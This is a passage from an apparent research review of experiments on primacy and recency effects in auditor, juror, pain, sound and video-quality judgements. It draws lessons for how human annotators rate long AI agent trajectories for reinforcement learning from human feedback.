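Many of those experiments use the going-concern judgement, in which an auditor assesses whether a company can stay in business. The evidence usually includes both good and bad news, such as a new bank loan and a lost customer, which researchers can present in either order. *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment* (Koch, Koehler and Yankova, 2016) reports two such experiments with a total of 253 experienced auditors from a large firm in Germany. Recency appeared both when auditors revised their judgement after each piece of evidence and when they could consider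 all the evidence before judging. Koch and colleagues liken the second condition to reviewing a file that someone else has put together, which is close to what an annotator does with a finished agent run.

In the third experiment of *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, the order of evidence affected auditors' judgements only when they gave one after each item. In the fourth, order also had an effect when they gave a single judgement at the end.

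Familiarity with the task may explain some of the disagreement. Pietsch and Messier's review, *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting* (2017), describes a 1993 experiment by Kennedy in which auditors who made one final going-concern judgement showed no recency, while business students who were new to the task did. *Recency effects in belief revision* (1994) also reports less recency among more experienced auditors. But Koch and colleagues' participants knew the task too, and Pietsch and Messier cite evidence that experience did not protect accountants who had a lot of information to process. Hiring expert annotators is therefore a reasonable but unreliable precaution against order effects.

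Effort has a more consistent effect. Koch and colleagues found that auditors who were more sceptical by temperament put more effort into the complex task with a single judgement, which reduced their recency. Kennedy found that recency also shrank when participants had to justify their judgements. Agent runs are long, technical and often dull, so raters who give only one rating at the end have good reason to save effort.

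The story model also matters for counterbalancing. Qiao and Lagnado cite Pennington and Hastie's earlier finding that jurors decided differently depending on whether they received evidence in story order or grouped by legal issue. Swapping the prosecution and defence cases avoids this problem because each case keeps its internal order, whereas reversing an agent run would break up the story.

These experiments use two orders to measure an order effect, but none tests whether a label pooled from both orders is more accurate than a label from one. In Qiao and Lagnado's first study, the item-by-item ratings gave a probability of guilt of 0.67 in one order and 0.48 in the other, so pooling them would give about 0.58. The case has no agreed correct probability, so nobody can say whether the pooled figure is closer to the truth than either of the others.

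### Recency when earlier evidence stays in view

Letting annotators scroll back through a run may not be enough to counter recency, because forgetting may not be its only cause. In the coloured-bead experiment in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, participants saw eight beads one at a time, and each bead stayed in a row at the top of the screen. They could see the whole sequence when they gave their last estimate, yet they still gave too much weight to the recent beads.

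In this task, unlike in legal and audit cases, the strength of every item is known. Participants saw the proportions of blue and green beads in each box, such as 60 to 40, so the correct probability follows from the number of beads of each colour in the sequence. That probability is the same when the sequence is reversed, so any difference in the final estimates must be an order effect.

These experiments gain their precision by using material very unlike a trajectory. No bead affects the next, and the legal and audit studies use short statements that readers can understand in any order. Such experiments show that order alone can change a judgement, which studies of real runs can rarely do, but not how large the change would be for someone following a chain of causes through two hundred steps. None of the researchers trained a reward model, so it is unknown how much of a 19-point shift would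 remain after fitting a reward to thousands of labels.

Participants in the bead task restated their overall estimate after every draw, as did the participants in Qiao and Lagnado's study who showed recency. Asking raters to judge only the latest step might avoid recency, since they would have no running opinion to revise. Neither study tested this.

### Self-review and written documentation

The closest controlled tests of a checklist come from auditing. In *Eliminating recency with self‐review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) studied staff auditors, the junior members of an audit team, making going-concern judgements. The auditors showed recency, and a simple self-review eliminated it. Later researchers describe self-review as a step in which the auditor weights each factor that affects the company's survival. Auditors who reviewed their own work were also less likely to choose an audit report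 that contradicted their judgement. Ashton and Kennedy consider the technique extremely easy to implement.

For agent runs, the equivalent would be a short pause before the end-of-run rating, when the rater goes back over the main events and decides how much each should count. In the early-break run, this would remind the rater of the deletion at step 10 and the repair at step 20.

Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, tested a different precaution, requiring auditors to document their work in writing. They expected documentation to make auditors put in more effort, pay closer attention, and understand and recall more of the evidence. As Pietsch and Messier recount, only the auditors who did not have to write anything showed recency. The auditors gave a judgement after each piece of evidence, as people giving running ratings do, and recency is most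 common in that condition. A developer who needs running ratings could therefore ask for a written reason with each one, although that would add a lot of work on a run with eighty steps.

Later studies of self-review are mostly favourable but mixed. Suartana (2008), in *Upaya Meningkatkan Kualitas Pertimbangan Audit Melalui Self_Review*, found that self-review significantly reduced errors in going-concern evaluations. Another Indonesian experiment, *The Influence of Accountability and Self Review to Debiasing Audit Judgment*, combined self-review with accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's judgement. Their combined effect depended on participants' locus of control, or how far they believed they controlled what happened to them (p = 0.038). A remedy that depends on the rater's personality would be hard to build into a labelling protocol. The data did not support several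 of the experiment's other hypotheses.

Self-review and documentation both prompt the auditor to consider the evidence more carefully, but the auditor still makes the overall judgement. The audit experiments therefore support using a checklist to prepare for an overall rating. They do not test a checklist whose answers the developer combines using a fixed formula.

If these methods work by increasing effort, they may not help with every order effect. Pietsch and Messier note that in earlier psychological experiments, measures that made people pay more attention eliminated primacy or turned it into recency. Similarly, a checklist might get raters who skim the second half of a long run, and judge it by its opening, to read to the end. They might then give the end too much weight. Paying raters for accuracy is also unproven as an alternative. The review mentions laboratory markets in which traders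 showed recency despite earning more for better performance, though the experiment had no comparison group without the incentive.

Another option is to have several people discuss a trajectory and label it together. *An Analysis of Group Influences on Going Concern Auditor Judgments* (2003) reports recency in the judgements of individual auditors from large American firms, but no important recency in group judgements. However, a group of three uses three people's time to produce one label. Having a second person review the first one's label would take less labour, but there is little evidence for it. *Recency effects in belief revision* considers auditors who review a subordinate's biased judgement, and finds only weak support for the idea that the reviewer's experience changes the outcome.

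### How a written exercise can introduce its own bias

In *An examination of methods of improving audit judgment*, Chung (1997) asked 139 accountants to evaluate a company's internal controls, the procedures that protect it from error and fraud. Before reading the case, 67 of them wrote down situations that would make such controls strong and others that would make them weak. Chung varied which kind they wrote first, and separately shuffled the facts of the case for every participant.

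Those who began with strengths rated the controls 3.49 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.03 for those who began with weaknesses. Chung had predicted this primacy effect because people who have just written one kind of argument notice more facts that fit it. The evidence is modest, since the reported p-value of 0.038 comes from a one-sided test and a two-sided test would give about 0.08.

In a trajectory checklist, a first question about faults could similarly lead raters to look for faults. Asking the questions after the run does not fully solve this, because someone who has filled in the same form for fifty runs already knows the questions when they start the next one. Shuffling the questions is the better safeguard.

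Accountants who did the exercise also found the whole task harder, at 4.16 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.20 for those who went straight to the case. They gave lower ratings overall, particularly those with one to eighteen months of audit experience. In that group the average was 2.98 with the exercise and 3.93 without it. Lower ratings may reflect healthy caution, but a developer who introduces a checklist halfway through a project could mistake such a drop for a decline in the agents' performance.

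Another of Chung's experiments tested counterexplanation, in which people argue against their first judgement before making a final one. This improved the accuracy of inaccurate judgements but reduced that of accurate ones. Asking every rater to argue against their first impression would therefore help most where first impressions are usually wrong. Self-review seems safer for a protocol, because raters return to the evidence without having to assume they made a mistake.

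### Filler tasks and short delays

*Order effects in choice are selectively modulated by cognitive load* (Bhui, 2022) examined whether a brief distraction can weaken primacy or recency, depending on its timing. In each trial, participants saw five abstract digital artworks one after another, then chose their favourite or said they liked all five equally. If position had no effect, each position would get about a fifth of the choices.

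In the first experiment, 69 students either waited for about six seconds between artworks or spent that time on a small task, such as typing the letter that comes before "r" in the alphabet. In the first half of the session, the task reduced choices of the first artwork from 25 to 21 per cent. Bhui attributes this to people using quiet intervals to rehearse what they have already seen, which mostly benefits the earliest items. The effect faded in the second half, probably because participants got used to the interruptions.

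In the second experiment, with 113 participants, the task came after the last artwork and took about ten seconds. Choices of the last artwork fell from 25 to 21 per cent, and choices of the first did not fall. This agrees with the shopping study by Sörqvist and colleagues, in which a delay filled with another activity before the rating also reduced the recency effect.

Typing letters for ten seconds takes far less time than reading the run again, but it may also make raters worse at telling good from bad. The share of participants who said they had no favourite rose from 5 to 7 per cent with the delay, and from 3 to 5 per cent in the first experiment, where the evidence for a real increase was weaker. A distraction could do more harm to a rater who has to remember a technical fault from the middle of a run than to someone choosing a picture they like.

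The artworks were also separate options. A rater who watches two complete runs in turn and picks the better one is much like Bhui's participants, so a filler task might reduce the advantage of the run they saw last. It is less clear whether a filler task would change how much weight the rater gives to the last steps within each run. The shopping study is closer to that question because its participants rated a whole set of items.

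Tiredness also affected which artwork people chose. In the first experiment's trials without a filler task, people chose the first artwork 25 per cent of the time in the first half of the session but 18 per cent in the second half, when they probably chose the last one more often. If raters of agent runs change in the same way, the direction of an order effect could depend on whether they judge a run in the morning or at the end of a long shift. A correction that uses the same position weights all day would then be slightly wrong for much of the day.

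### Evidence that arrives over several weeks

A delay after the last item may reduce recency, but spreading the items out can increase it. Rottman and Zhang (2025), in *Learning about causal relations that change over time*, had 186 people learn from 24 events whether an imaginary medicine caused a side effect. Each participant did the task twice, with different medicines. The events came about 15 seconds apart in one version and once a day for 24 days in the other, where participants usually answered the questions the day after the last event. For about half the participants, the medicine had no effect in the first twelve events and a strong one in the last twelve. The others saw the reverse.

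Participants then answered five kinds of question about the medicine's overall effect. None showed a significant order effect when the events came back to back, while four showed recency when the events came daily. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because the difference between the two versions was not significant for any of the five in the main analysis. It was significant for three when Rottman and Zhang used only the task each participant did first.

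Forgetting the early events does not explain the pattern well. In the fast version, participants remembered the first event much better than those in the middle, yet their overall judgements showed no primacy. In the daily version, they remembered the last event no better than the middle ones, yet they gave the later part more weight in their judgements. Similarly, Bhui found that the filler tasks changed which artworks people chose without a matching change in which ones they remembered. Tools that help annotators find earlier steps, such as a searchable log, may therefore improve recall but leave some of the order effect.

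Instructions did not remove the recency effect either. In the daily version, it was largest, at about half a standard deviation, on the question that explicitly asked for an average over all 24 days. Participants had just answered separate questions about the early and more recent days, and had correctly reported that the medicine's effect had changed.

Few annotators spend 24 days on one run, but some tasks take many hours to label, and an annotator may split the work over several sittings. They may then rate the whole run several days after reading its first part. They could instead rate each part before they stop for the day, while all of its steps are equally fresh in their memory.

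## Experiments on people rating long experiences and videos

When Qiao and Lagnado's participants had to rate a criminal case after each piece of evidence, they gave extra weight to the last piece. Experiments with pain, noise and video have produced the opposite result. For example, people who rate each moment of an unpleasant sound are less influenced by its ending when they later rate the whole. A developer considering whether to collect ratings throughout an agent run needs to know which result is more likely to hold there.

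As with the shopping trips, researchers can reorder sounds and video clips without changing their content, so these experiments isolate the effect of order.

### Pain with and without running ratings

Ariely (1998), in *Combining Experiences Over Time*, used a vise to squeeze one finger of each of 40 participants. He started at each person's pain threshold, then varied the pressure in different patterns for 10, 20 or 40 seconds. After each episode, participants rated its overall pain from 0 to 100. Everyone went through the same 21 episodes twice. In one round they gave only the overall rating, and in the other they also moved a cursor throughout to show their pain at each moment. Ariely varied which round came first. He converted each person's ratings to a common scale with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.

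In some episodes the pressure rose steadily, and in others it fell steadily through the same range. Two further patterns changed direction halfway. The gaps between average ratings were as follows:

| Comparison | Gap without running ratings | Gap with running ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rising minus falling | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| Falling then rising, minus rising then falling | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Constant strong minus constant mild pressure | 22.0 | 23.0 |

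Without running ratings, participants rated rising pain about one standard deviation worse than falling pain with the same total. Running ratings removed almost two thirds of that gap. The gap between strong and mild pressure did not shrink, as it would have if using the cursor had simply made people reluctant to give extreme ratings.

Running ratings also made participants less sensitive to how long the pain lasted. Longer episodes generally got worse ratings, but length made less difference in the round with the cursor. Ariely suspects that participants relied on the average of their own cursor positions, and an average does not grow with time. Annotators who did the same might rate an agent that wanders for two hundred steps no worse than one that wanders for fifty. A protocol that uses running ratings should therefore include a separate rating of efficiency or a count of wasted steps.

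### Noises with silences between them

A noticeable break in an episode can reduce the influence of its ending in much the same way. *On the Making of an Experience* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2000) independently varied whether an experience had breaks and whether people rated it as it happened. In the first experiment, 54 students listened to annoying sounds, each made of ten five-second stretches at different intensities. The intensity followed one of four patterns with the same total: rising, falling, falling then rising, or rising then falling. Every student heard each pattern both without breaks and with five-second silences between the stretches. After each sound, they rated how annoying it had been overall, from 0 to 100. One group gave only this rating, and the other also rated the annoyance continuously during the sound.

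The table compares sounds whose intensity was rising at the end with sounds whose intensity was falling. The first two rows combine both groups of students, and the last two combine both kinds of sound.

| Condition | Rising ending | Falling ending | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous sound | 81.5 | 51.3 | 30.1 |
| Sound with silences | 74.3 | 58.8 | 15.5 |
| Overall rating only | 79.6 | 52.0 | 27.6 |
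| Overall and running ratings | 76.2 | 57.7 | 18.5 |

Silences halved the gap, and running ratings reduced it by a third. The evidence for the silences is stronger. Ariely and Zauberman tested the effect of running ratings separately for rising and falling endings and reported p-values of 0.046 and 0.024. These appear to be one-sided, and the two-sided values would be about 0.09 and 0.05. The test across all four patterns gave a clearer result, with a p-value of 0.002.

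The peak-end pattern doesn't fully explain these ratings. It predicts equal ratings for a sound that gets louder throughout and one that gets quieter and then louder, because both have the same loudest moment and the same ending. But students rated all four loudness patterns differently. The beginning also affected the ratings, which is a reason not to design a labelling protocol solely around the worst and last moments.

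### When weakening the ending is a mistake

In the second experiment, 120 students answered questions about how they liked to invest, then watched the performance of four share portfolios that a computer had supposedly chosen for them. Five bars showed the levels of the five shares in each portfolio. The bars moved smoothly for half the students and jumped in five steps for the others. Again, only some students gave running ratings. Because all the presentations lasted equally long, this experiment also addresses the objection that the silences in the sound experiment worked only by adding time.

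Both the steps and the running ratings reduced the difference in satisfaction between portfolios that rose and portfolios that fell. Ariely and Zauberman found no significant interaction between the two, so their effects were roughly additive. A developer who inserts breaks might therefore also benefit from collecting running ratings.

It is less clear that the students' judgements improved. Listeners keep nothing from an annoying sound after it ends, so they have little reason to rate a rising one as much worse than a falling one, but investors keep whatever their shares are worth at the end. A student who was much happier with the rising portfolio therefore had a good reason to be, but the breaks and running ratings still weakened that preference.

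The final state deserves extra weight in agent runs too, so protocols that use breaks or running ratings need a separate rating of the final result, just as protocols that use chunking do.

### How a break changes the arithmetic

Ariely and Zauberman explain the effect of breaks with two assumptions. The first is that once part of an experience is over, people remember how good or bad it was overall, but not how it changed. The second is that people combine several parts mostly by averaging them.

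In their worked example, a person's enjoyment of a play rises from 4 to 9 in steps of one point. The person's rating of any unbroken stretch is halfway between their average and final enjoyment. The whole play averages 6.5 and ends at 9, so it gets 7.75. In reverse, the play has the same average but ends at 4, so it gets 5.25. If the play has three acts, the person rates each act by this rule and averages the results.

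| Division of the play | Improving play | Worsening play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unbroken stretch | 7.75 | 5.25 | 2.5 |
| Three acts of two values each | 6.75 | 6.25 | 0.5 |
| Six separate parts | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0 |

In general, if enjoyment changes by one point at a time and each part contains m values, the gap is (m − 1)/2, so it depends on the length of the parts and not on the length of the play. Under this rule, a developer who always split runs into ten-step segments would get the same gap for an 80-step run as for an 800-step run with an equally steep trend.

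Despite the breaks, participants in these experiments rated the whole episode only once, at the end, whereas full chunking would have them rate each part separately. Breaks therefore require less labelling than chunking, since a developer could pause briefly after each section of a run and still collect only one label. But participants had to combine the parts into an overall rating themselves, and the ending still had some influence. Ariely and Zauberman attribute this remaining influence to the mildness of their breaks, because people can still experience several parts as one episode when the parts follow closely and share a context.

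One result from the pain study suggests that order may matter less when the parts are more distinct. At the end of the session, Ariely asked participants to rate the pain of the whole experiment. Their answers were related to the average of their earlier ratings but not to the order of stronger and weaker episodes. This was a weak test because each person gave only one answer and the episodes came in random order.

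### Where the breaks fall

In four later experiments in *Differential partitioning of extended experiences*, Ariely and Zauberman (2003) found that more breaks led people to weight the parts of an experience more equally. Placing a break at a high or low point also changed how people rated the whole experience and what they expected to come next.

The rule from the play shows how this could affect an agent run. Suppose the quality of a run's six stages is 8, 8, 2, 8, 8 and 8, where the 2 is a serious fault that the agent then repairs. If the developer divides the run into two parts of three stages, the first part ends on the fault and gets 4, the second gets 8, and the run gets 6. With three parts of two stages, the fault and its repair fall in one part, and the same run gets 7.5.

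Breaks at fixed intervals will sometimes fall right after a fault, as a break after step 10 would in the early-break coding run. Placing breaks where the agent finishes a subtask would avoid many such cases, but a person or program has to find those places first. It is easier to vary the position of the breaks between raters, as with segment boundaries.

This section's evidence for breaks comes from one pair of researchers, so it needs independent confirmation. Another reason for caution is that in 2021 a journal retracted a paper on honesty that Ariely had co-written, because one of its datasets was fabricated. Ariely has denied fabricating the data, and the retraction did not concern the experiments on pain, sound or portfolios. Running ratings also have support from other researchers, who studied television pictures.

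### The same fault early and late in a video

Aldridge, Davidoff and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement of scene-dependent quality variations in digitally coded television pictures*, asked viewers to rate compressed video clips of 10 and 30 seconds. In the longer clips, identical compression faults lowered the rating by about half a point more on a five-point scale when they came in the last ten seconds than in the first ten. The researchers think short-term memory is probably the cause.

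An effect of that size could easily move an agent run across a pass mark.

*Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality* (Hands and Avons, 2001) reports five experiments. Viewers gave 30-second clips lower ratings when the picture was worst at the end rather than at the beginning. This difference disappeared when viewers also rated the picture continuously. How long a fault lasted had little effect on the ratings, and its peak severity predicted them best.

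Hands and Avons interpret their results using the belief-adjustment model, which is surprising because Baird and Zelin's table of the model's predictions includes no case in which recency disappears when people rate more often. Hands and Avons' finding therefore supports using running ratings but does not settle why they work.

Results for longer videos are less clear. In *Study of Temporal Effects on Subjective Video Quality of Experience*, Bampis, Li and colleagues (2017) had 56 people watch videos of at least a minute on a phone. The videos simulated a poor connection, with blurred pictures, freezes or both. Viewers moved a rating bar throughout and gave an overall rating at the end. The overall ratings often did not distinguish between different kinds of interruption. Bampis and colleagues suggest recency as one reason, since more than 15 seconds of normal playback had usually passed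 before viewers gave their overall rating.

Averages of the running ratings distinguished the same kinds of interruption more clearly, partly because, for most kinds, Bampis and colleagues averaged only the ratings given after the connection had worsened. Averages over the whole video correlated well with the overall ratings. That might mean recency was weak, or that rating every moment had already reduced it. We can't tell which, because no group in the study gave only overall ratings.

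### What a slider misses

Continuous rating creates its own errors because people take time to respond. Pinson and Wolf, in *Comparing subjective video quality testing methodologies*, had 20 viewers move a slider while they watched half an hour of short clips from earlier experiments. When the picture changed from poor to very good, viewers took about 6 to 8 seconds to move the slider to the right place. Ariely noticed a similar delay at the start of each pain episode and left out the first four seconds of cursor ratings.

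This kind of delay causes the most trouble at the end of a recording. One clip in the Pinson and Wolf study deteriorated sharply in its last two seconds. Viewers in an earlier experiment had lowered the slider in time to give it about 60 out of 100, but the new viewers left it at about 80. If an agent broke something in the last few seconds of a screen recording, the running ratings might hardly show it. Averaging the ratings would not correct this, because the error would come from raters moving the slider too slowly.

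Viewers may also concentrate on moving the slider in the right direction and lose track of where it stands on the scale. Pinson and Wolf mention this drift as a possible problem but did not measure it. They found that the order of clips mattered. Several viewers gave a videotape recording a perfect score when it came early in the session, before they had seen any studio-quality pictures. Viewers who saw the same recording later gave it ratings closer to those from the earlier experiment. Pinson and Wolf recommend at least two random orders, and ideally a different one for each viewer.

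Ratings can also lag because people are slow to forgive. In the study by Bampis and colleagues, viewers' ratings dropped sharply when the video froze and recovered more slowly once it resumed, an effect engineers call hysteresis. *A Comparative Evaluation of Temporal Pooling Methods for Blind Video Quality Assessment* (2020) distinguishes hysteresis from recency and describes a formula that uses the worst quality in the preceding frames to represent viewers' memory at any moment. In the early-break coding run, a forgiving rater would restore a high rating at step 20, when the agent puts the deleted file back, but a less forgiving one might keep it low until step 40. The average of the running ratings would then count the deletion for twenty steps too many.

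Some viewers barely respond while watching, including one in a study by Bampis and colleagues who did not move the rating bar during either of two playback freezes. The researchers compared the timing of each viewer's ratings with everyone else's and discarded ratings for individual videos rather than excluding any viewer entirely. The usual check, which uses only overall ratings, would have excluded seven of the 56 viewers. A project that collects running ratings of agent runs would need a similar check and people to maintain it.

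Most of these problems come from rating something while it plays. An annotator reading a written log can answer a question about each step before reading the next, which avoids the lag and drift of a slider. Logs or paused recordings are therefore better than continuous playback for collecting running ratings, though stopping at every step takes longer.

### How short a clip can be

Short segments limit order effects, but raters need to see enough to judge. In *On the Optimal Presentation Duration for Subjective Video Quality Assessment*, Mercer Moss, Wang and colleagues (2016) showed 24 students pairs of clips. Each pair contained an original and a degraded version of the same scene, and the clips lasted 1.5, 3, 5, 7 or 10 seconds. The researchers took a larger difference between the two ratings as a sign that the viewer had detected the fault more accurately.

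By this measure, 1.5-second clips did slightly but significantly worse than clips of 5, 7 or 10 seconds, which did not differ significantly from one another. Half the students named five seconds as the shortest length at which they felt confident, and none named ten. Mercer Moss and colleagues recommend five-second clips for this kind of test. If a viewer needs five seconds to vote, comparing two five-second clips takes 15 seconds, while comparing two ten-second clips takes 25.

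The recommendation covers only scenes that stay roughly constant. In one of the four scenes, the camera zoomed out and then stopped, leaving text in a still picture. Viewers detected faults best in the full ten-second version of this scene, probably because compression damage is easier to see on still text. An agent run resembles this scene more than the other three, because late steps can be quite different from earlier ones and can reveal an earlier fault. We therefore can't use the five-second viewing time to decide how many steps a segment needs.

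Clip length made no significant difference when the damage was severe and had its clearest effect when the damage was moderate. For agent runs, this suggests that short segments may be enough for raters to catch a deleted database but not a questionable design decision.

Segment ratings may also run lower than whole-run ratings. Mercer Moss and colleagues describe an earlier study in which viewers rated videos of one to four minutes more favourably than clips of 10 to 30 seconds. The researchers thought people watching longer videos became absorbed in the content and less critical of the picture. If annotators react similarly, scores could fall when a developer switches from whole runs to segments, even though the agents have not changed. Mixing the two kinds of label in one dataset would make the problem worse.

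### Weights that fade with time

Video engineers have long estimated how much each moment contributes to an overall rating, which is close to the purpose of position weights in a preference model. In *Time-varying Image Quality*, Hamberg and de Ridder (1999) had people continuously rate a three-minute video and give overall ratings to segments of 10, 30, 60 and 180 seconds. Hamberg and de Ridder then looked for a formula that would turn the continuous ratings into the overall ones.

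Their formula gives more weight to recent moments and to severe faults. *3D Video Quality Assessment* (2018) writes out a version with the same two ingredients:

Q = [(1/N) Σ qᵢᵖ e^((i − N)/τ)]^(1/p)

Here N is the number of frames and qᵢ is the score of frame i, which can be read as the severity of its faults. The time constant τ sets how quickly the weight of earlier frames fades, and the power p sets how strongly severe faults dominate. If p is 1 and τ is very large, the formula gives the plain average.

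Hamberg and de Ridder got the best fit with a time constant of 26 seconds and a power of 3. A moment t seconds before the end therefore has weight e^(−t/26). The weight halves with every 18 seconds further from the end and is down to a tenth one minute before it. In a three-minute video, the last 26 seconds carry 63 per cent of the total weight.

The power of 3 makes a fault twice as severe as another count eight times as much before the weights apply, and fading takes 54 seconds to cancel that difference. This is why Hamberg and de Ridder conclude that people rely mainly on the worst events, even though the weights fall steeply with time.

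The fitted values agree reasonably well with the earlier finding of Aldridge and colleagues. Suppose a 30-second clip has a fault that lowers picture quality by three points for ten seconds. With the weights scaled to add up to 1, the formula lowers the overall rating by 2.3 points if the fault comes at the end and by 1.8 if it comes at the beginning. The difference is about half a point, and would be smaller for a milder fault.

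These numbers probably do not fit people rating agent trajectories. An annotator who spends ten seconds on each step of an eighty-step run takes more than thirteen minutes. With a time constant of 26 seconds, the last five steps would get 85 per cent of the weight, which is hard to believe of someone who can take notes and scroll back. The form of the formula, with one part for position and another for severity, might still carry over. A correction that uses position alone would assume that raters discount a deleted database at step 10 as much as a misspelt comment at the same step.

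Later video models account for the effect of a session's beginning on its rating, as well as the effect of its end. *Cumulative Quality Modeling for HTTP Adaptive Streaming* (2019) describes research in which faults near either end of a viewing session affected its overall rating. It also reports that ITU-T P.1203, an international standard for predicting how people will rate streamed video, accounts for both primacy and recency. The standard's P.1203.3 component takes a picture score and a sound score for each second of a session.

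Calibrating such a model requires a lot of labelling. Robitza, Ramachandra Rao and colleagues (2020), in *ITU-T Standardized Bitstream-based Video Quality Models*, report that the developers of P.1203 used over 1,000 sequences and more than 25,000 ratings. The standard applies to sessions of 30 seconds to five minutes, and its predictions correlate with viewers' average ratings at 0.81 to 0.89. Agent runs vary more in length and content than streamed video, so a model for them would probably need at least as much data.

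The purpose is different too. A streaming company wants to predict how customers will remember a film, so its engineers include recency in the formula. Someone training an agent would estimate the same weights to remove their influence. Any formula that predicts the ratings can serve the streaming company, but removing the bias also requires knowing how much of the weight on the ending is bias and how much the ending deserves, which can't be determined from ratings alone.

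### Why running ratings have opposite effects

Running ratings produced strong recency in Qiao and Lagnado's court-case experiment. But they weakened the influence of endings in the pain, sound and portfolio experiments, and removed recency in Hands and Avons's video experiments. The most likely explanation is that participants were answering different questions.

Participants judging the court case kept revising one estimate of guilt. People rating pain or noise rated only the current moment, then answered a separate question about the whole experience, so they had no running estimate to revise.

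Evidence from video supports the idea that such ratings are about the moment. Pinson and Wolf showed the same clips in two orders and measured how long earlier pictures kept affecting a viewer's slider position. The effect disappeared after about 14 seconds. They had encouraged viewers to respond to rapid changes, and they note that other instructions might have given a different result. If so, the wording of the task can determine whether people rate the moment or the whole so far, which fits the explanation.

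However, the tasks differ in their material as well as in the question. Legal evidence supports or undermines a claim, and one fact can change the meaning of another, which isn't true of loud noises. None of these experiments varied the question while keeping the material the same. A developer could do so with agent runs by asking half the annotators "How good was this step?" and the other half "How well is the agent doing so far?" Both groups would then answer the same question about the run as a whole. If the question is the cause, the second group should show more recency. If both groups show it equally, the material is the more likely cause.

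Ariely favours a different but compatible explanation, that people reuse their own running ratings when they rate the whole experience. In the round with the cursor, a participant's average cursor position helped to predict the overall rating, after allowing for the peak, the ending and other features of the pain. In the round without it, the same average had a slightly negative relationship with the rating. The comparison is imperfect because both analyses used cursor positions from the round with the cursor. Those positions were bound to predict that round's ratings better, although this would not by itself explain the change of sign.

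If the overall rating is a blend of the average of the running ratings and the impression people would have formed without giving running ratings, the results suggest that the average makes up roughly 64 per cent of the blend for Ariely's steadily rising and falling pain, 44 per cent for his patterns that changed direction, and 33 per cent for the annoying sounds. Some of Ariely's participants said they still thought in terms of cursor positions in the round without a cursor, but he found no sign of this in their ratings.

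Ariely and Zauberman propose that rating each moment makes people divide the experience into parts, as a silence or a pause does. This can't be the whole explanation, because Qiao and Lagnado's evidence was most divided in the condition where recency was strongest. It also doesn't fit easily with the portfolio experiment. If running ratings worked only by creating breaks, they should have had less effect when the display already had breaks, and there was no clear sign of that. Those breaks were mild, though, so they may have left room for the ratings to divide the experience further.

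These explanations have similar consequences for a labelling protocol. Annotators should rate each step or segment by itself instead of updating a single score as they go, and the overall rating should be a separate question. If Ariely is right that people reuse their earlier ratings, showing annotators those ratings before they rate the whole would further weaken the influence of the ending.

But if running ratings help mainly by pulling the overall rating towards their average, the developer can calculate that average without asking for an overall rating. The annotator's time is then better used to check something the average leaves out, such as whether the shop's download button works when the agent has finished.

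## Experiments on people labelling agent trajectories

The most direct way to measure an order effect in trajectory labels would be to put the same event at different points in an agent's run, keep everything else the same, and compare the labels people give. A brief search of computer-science preprints, which did not cover journals, found no study that does this. In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues (2023) list primacy, recency and fatigue among the biases likely to affect people who label agents' behaviour, but they knew of no study that had measured them in such work.

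They also point out that many researchers test their methods with simulated raters, programs that pick whichever clip earns more reward on a scale the researchers already know. Simulated raters don't forget or tire, so tests with them can't show an order effect unless someone programs one in.

Some studies have examined the order in which people rate different agents. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), participants who rated two robots in turn gave the first an average of 3.86 and the second 3.35. The researchers suggest putting another task between the two sessions, similar to Bhui's filler tasks, but expect some influence to persist. *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026) describes a blinded study in which ten people compared clips of robots. The researchers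 paired the clips at random, balanced the pairs across participants, and gave participants three criteria, such as whether the movement was safe and repeatable. These precautions address only display order, and the study had no comparison group without the criteria.

### Regret and where a clip ends

Any test for recency effects in judgments of agent runs has to allow for raters who sensibly care about where a run ends. Knox and colleagues show how much this matters in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They collected 1,812 choices from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van moving around a ten-by-ten grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a small amount for each move. Participants learned these values first, so the researchers knew how many points a good clip was worth.

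The usual preference model uses partial return, the sum of a clip's rewards, but Knox and colleagues propose using regret, the shortfall from the best available decisions. When every action has a certain outcome, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [partial return + V(end)]

V is the highest total reward the agent could still collect from a given situation. Suppose each move costs 1 point, reaching the destination earns 50, and the van starts ten moves away, so V(start) is 40. A clip of three moves towards the destination has a partial return of −3 and ends where V is 43, so its regret is 0. A clip of three moves in the wrong direction also has a partial return of −3, but it ends where V is 37, so its regret is 6. Most people could tell these clips apart, even though their partial returns are equal.

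Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still had a correlation of at least 0.3 with how much V changed from the start of each clip to its end. Regret also predicted the choices better overall, with an average prediction error of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. When there were few labels to learn from, reward functions learned with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often.

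A rater whose labels match regret exactly can seem to have a recency bias, because the same mistake often lowers the score more when it comes late. Suppose a working download button is worth 50 points, each step takes away 1, and the coding agent must stop at step 80. If the agent deletes a configuration file at step 10, it can restore the file in one more step and loses about 2 points. If it deletes the file at step 80, it has no steps left to restore it and loses about 50. A researcher who found that raters penalized the late deletion 25 times as heavily might blame poor memory, even though the raters had judged the damage correctly.

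The delivery game could separate the two explanations. On a straight road, a van can go back one square and then forward two, or forward two and then back one. Both clips start and end in the same places, have the same partial return, and have a regret of 2. People who judged by either partial return or regret would therefore split evenly between the clips, and a consistent preference for one would suggest an order effect. Three moves are easy to remember, so a better test would use clips of perhaps thirty moves, with the same detour near the beginning or near the end.

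### Getting people to follow a chosen rule

The closest existing test of a labelling protocol uses the same delivery game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to make people's choices fit the preference model a developer plans to use. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training of agents on people's judgements. They randomly assigned participants to groups steered towards partial return, groups steered towards regret, or control groups. Again, everyone learned the game's reward values first.

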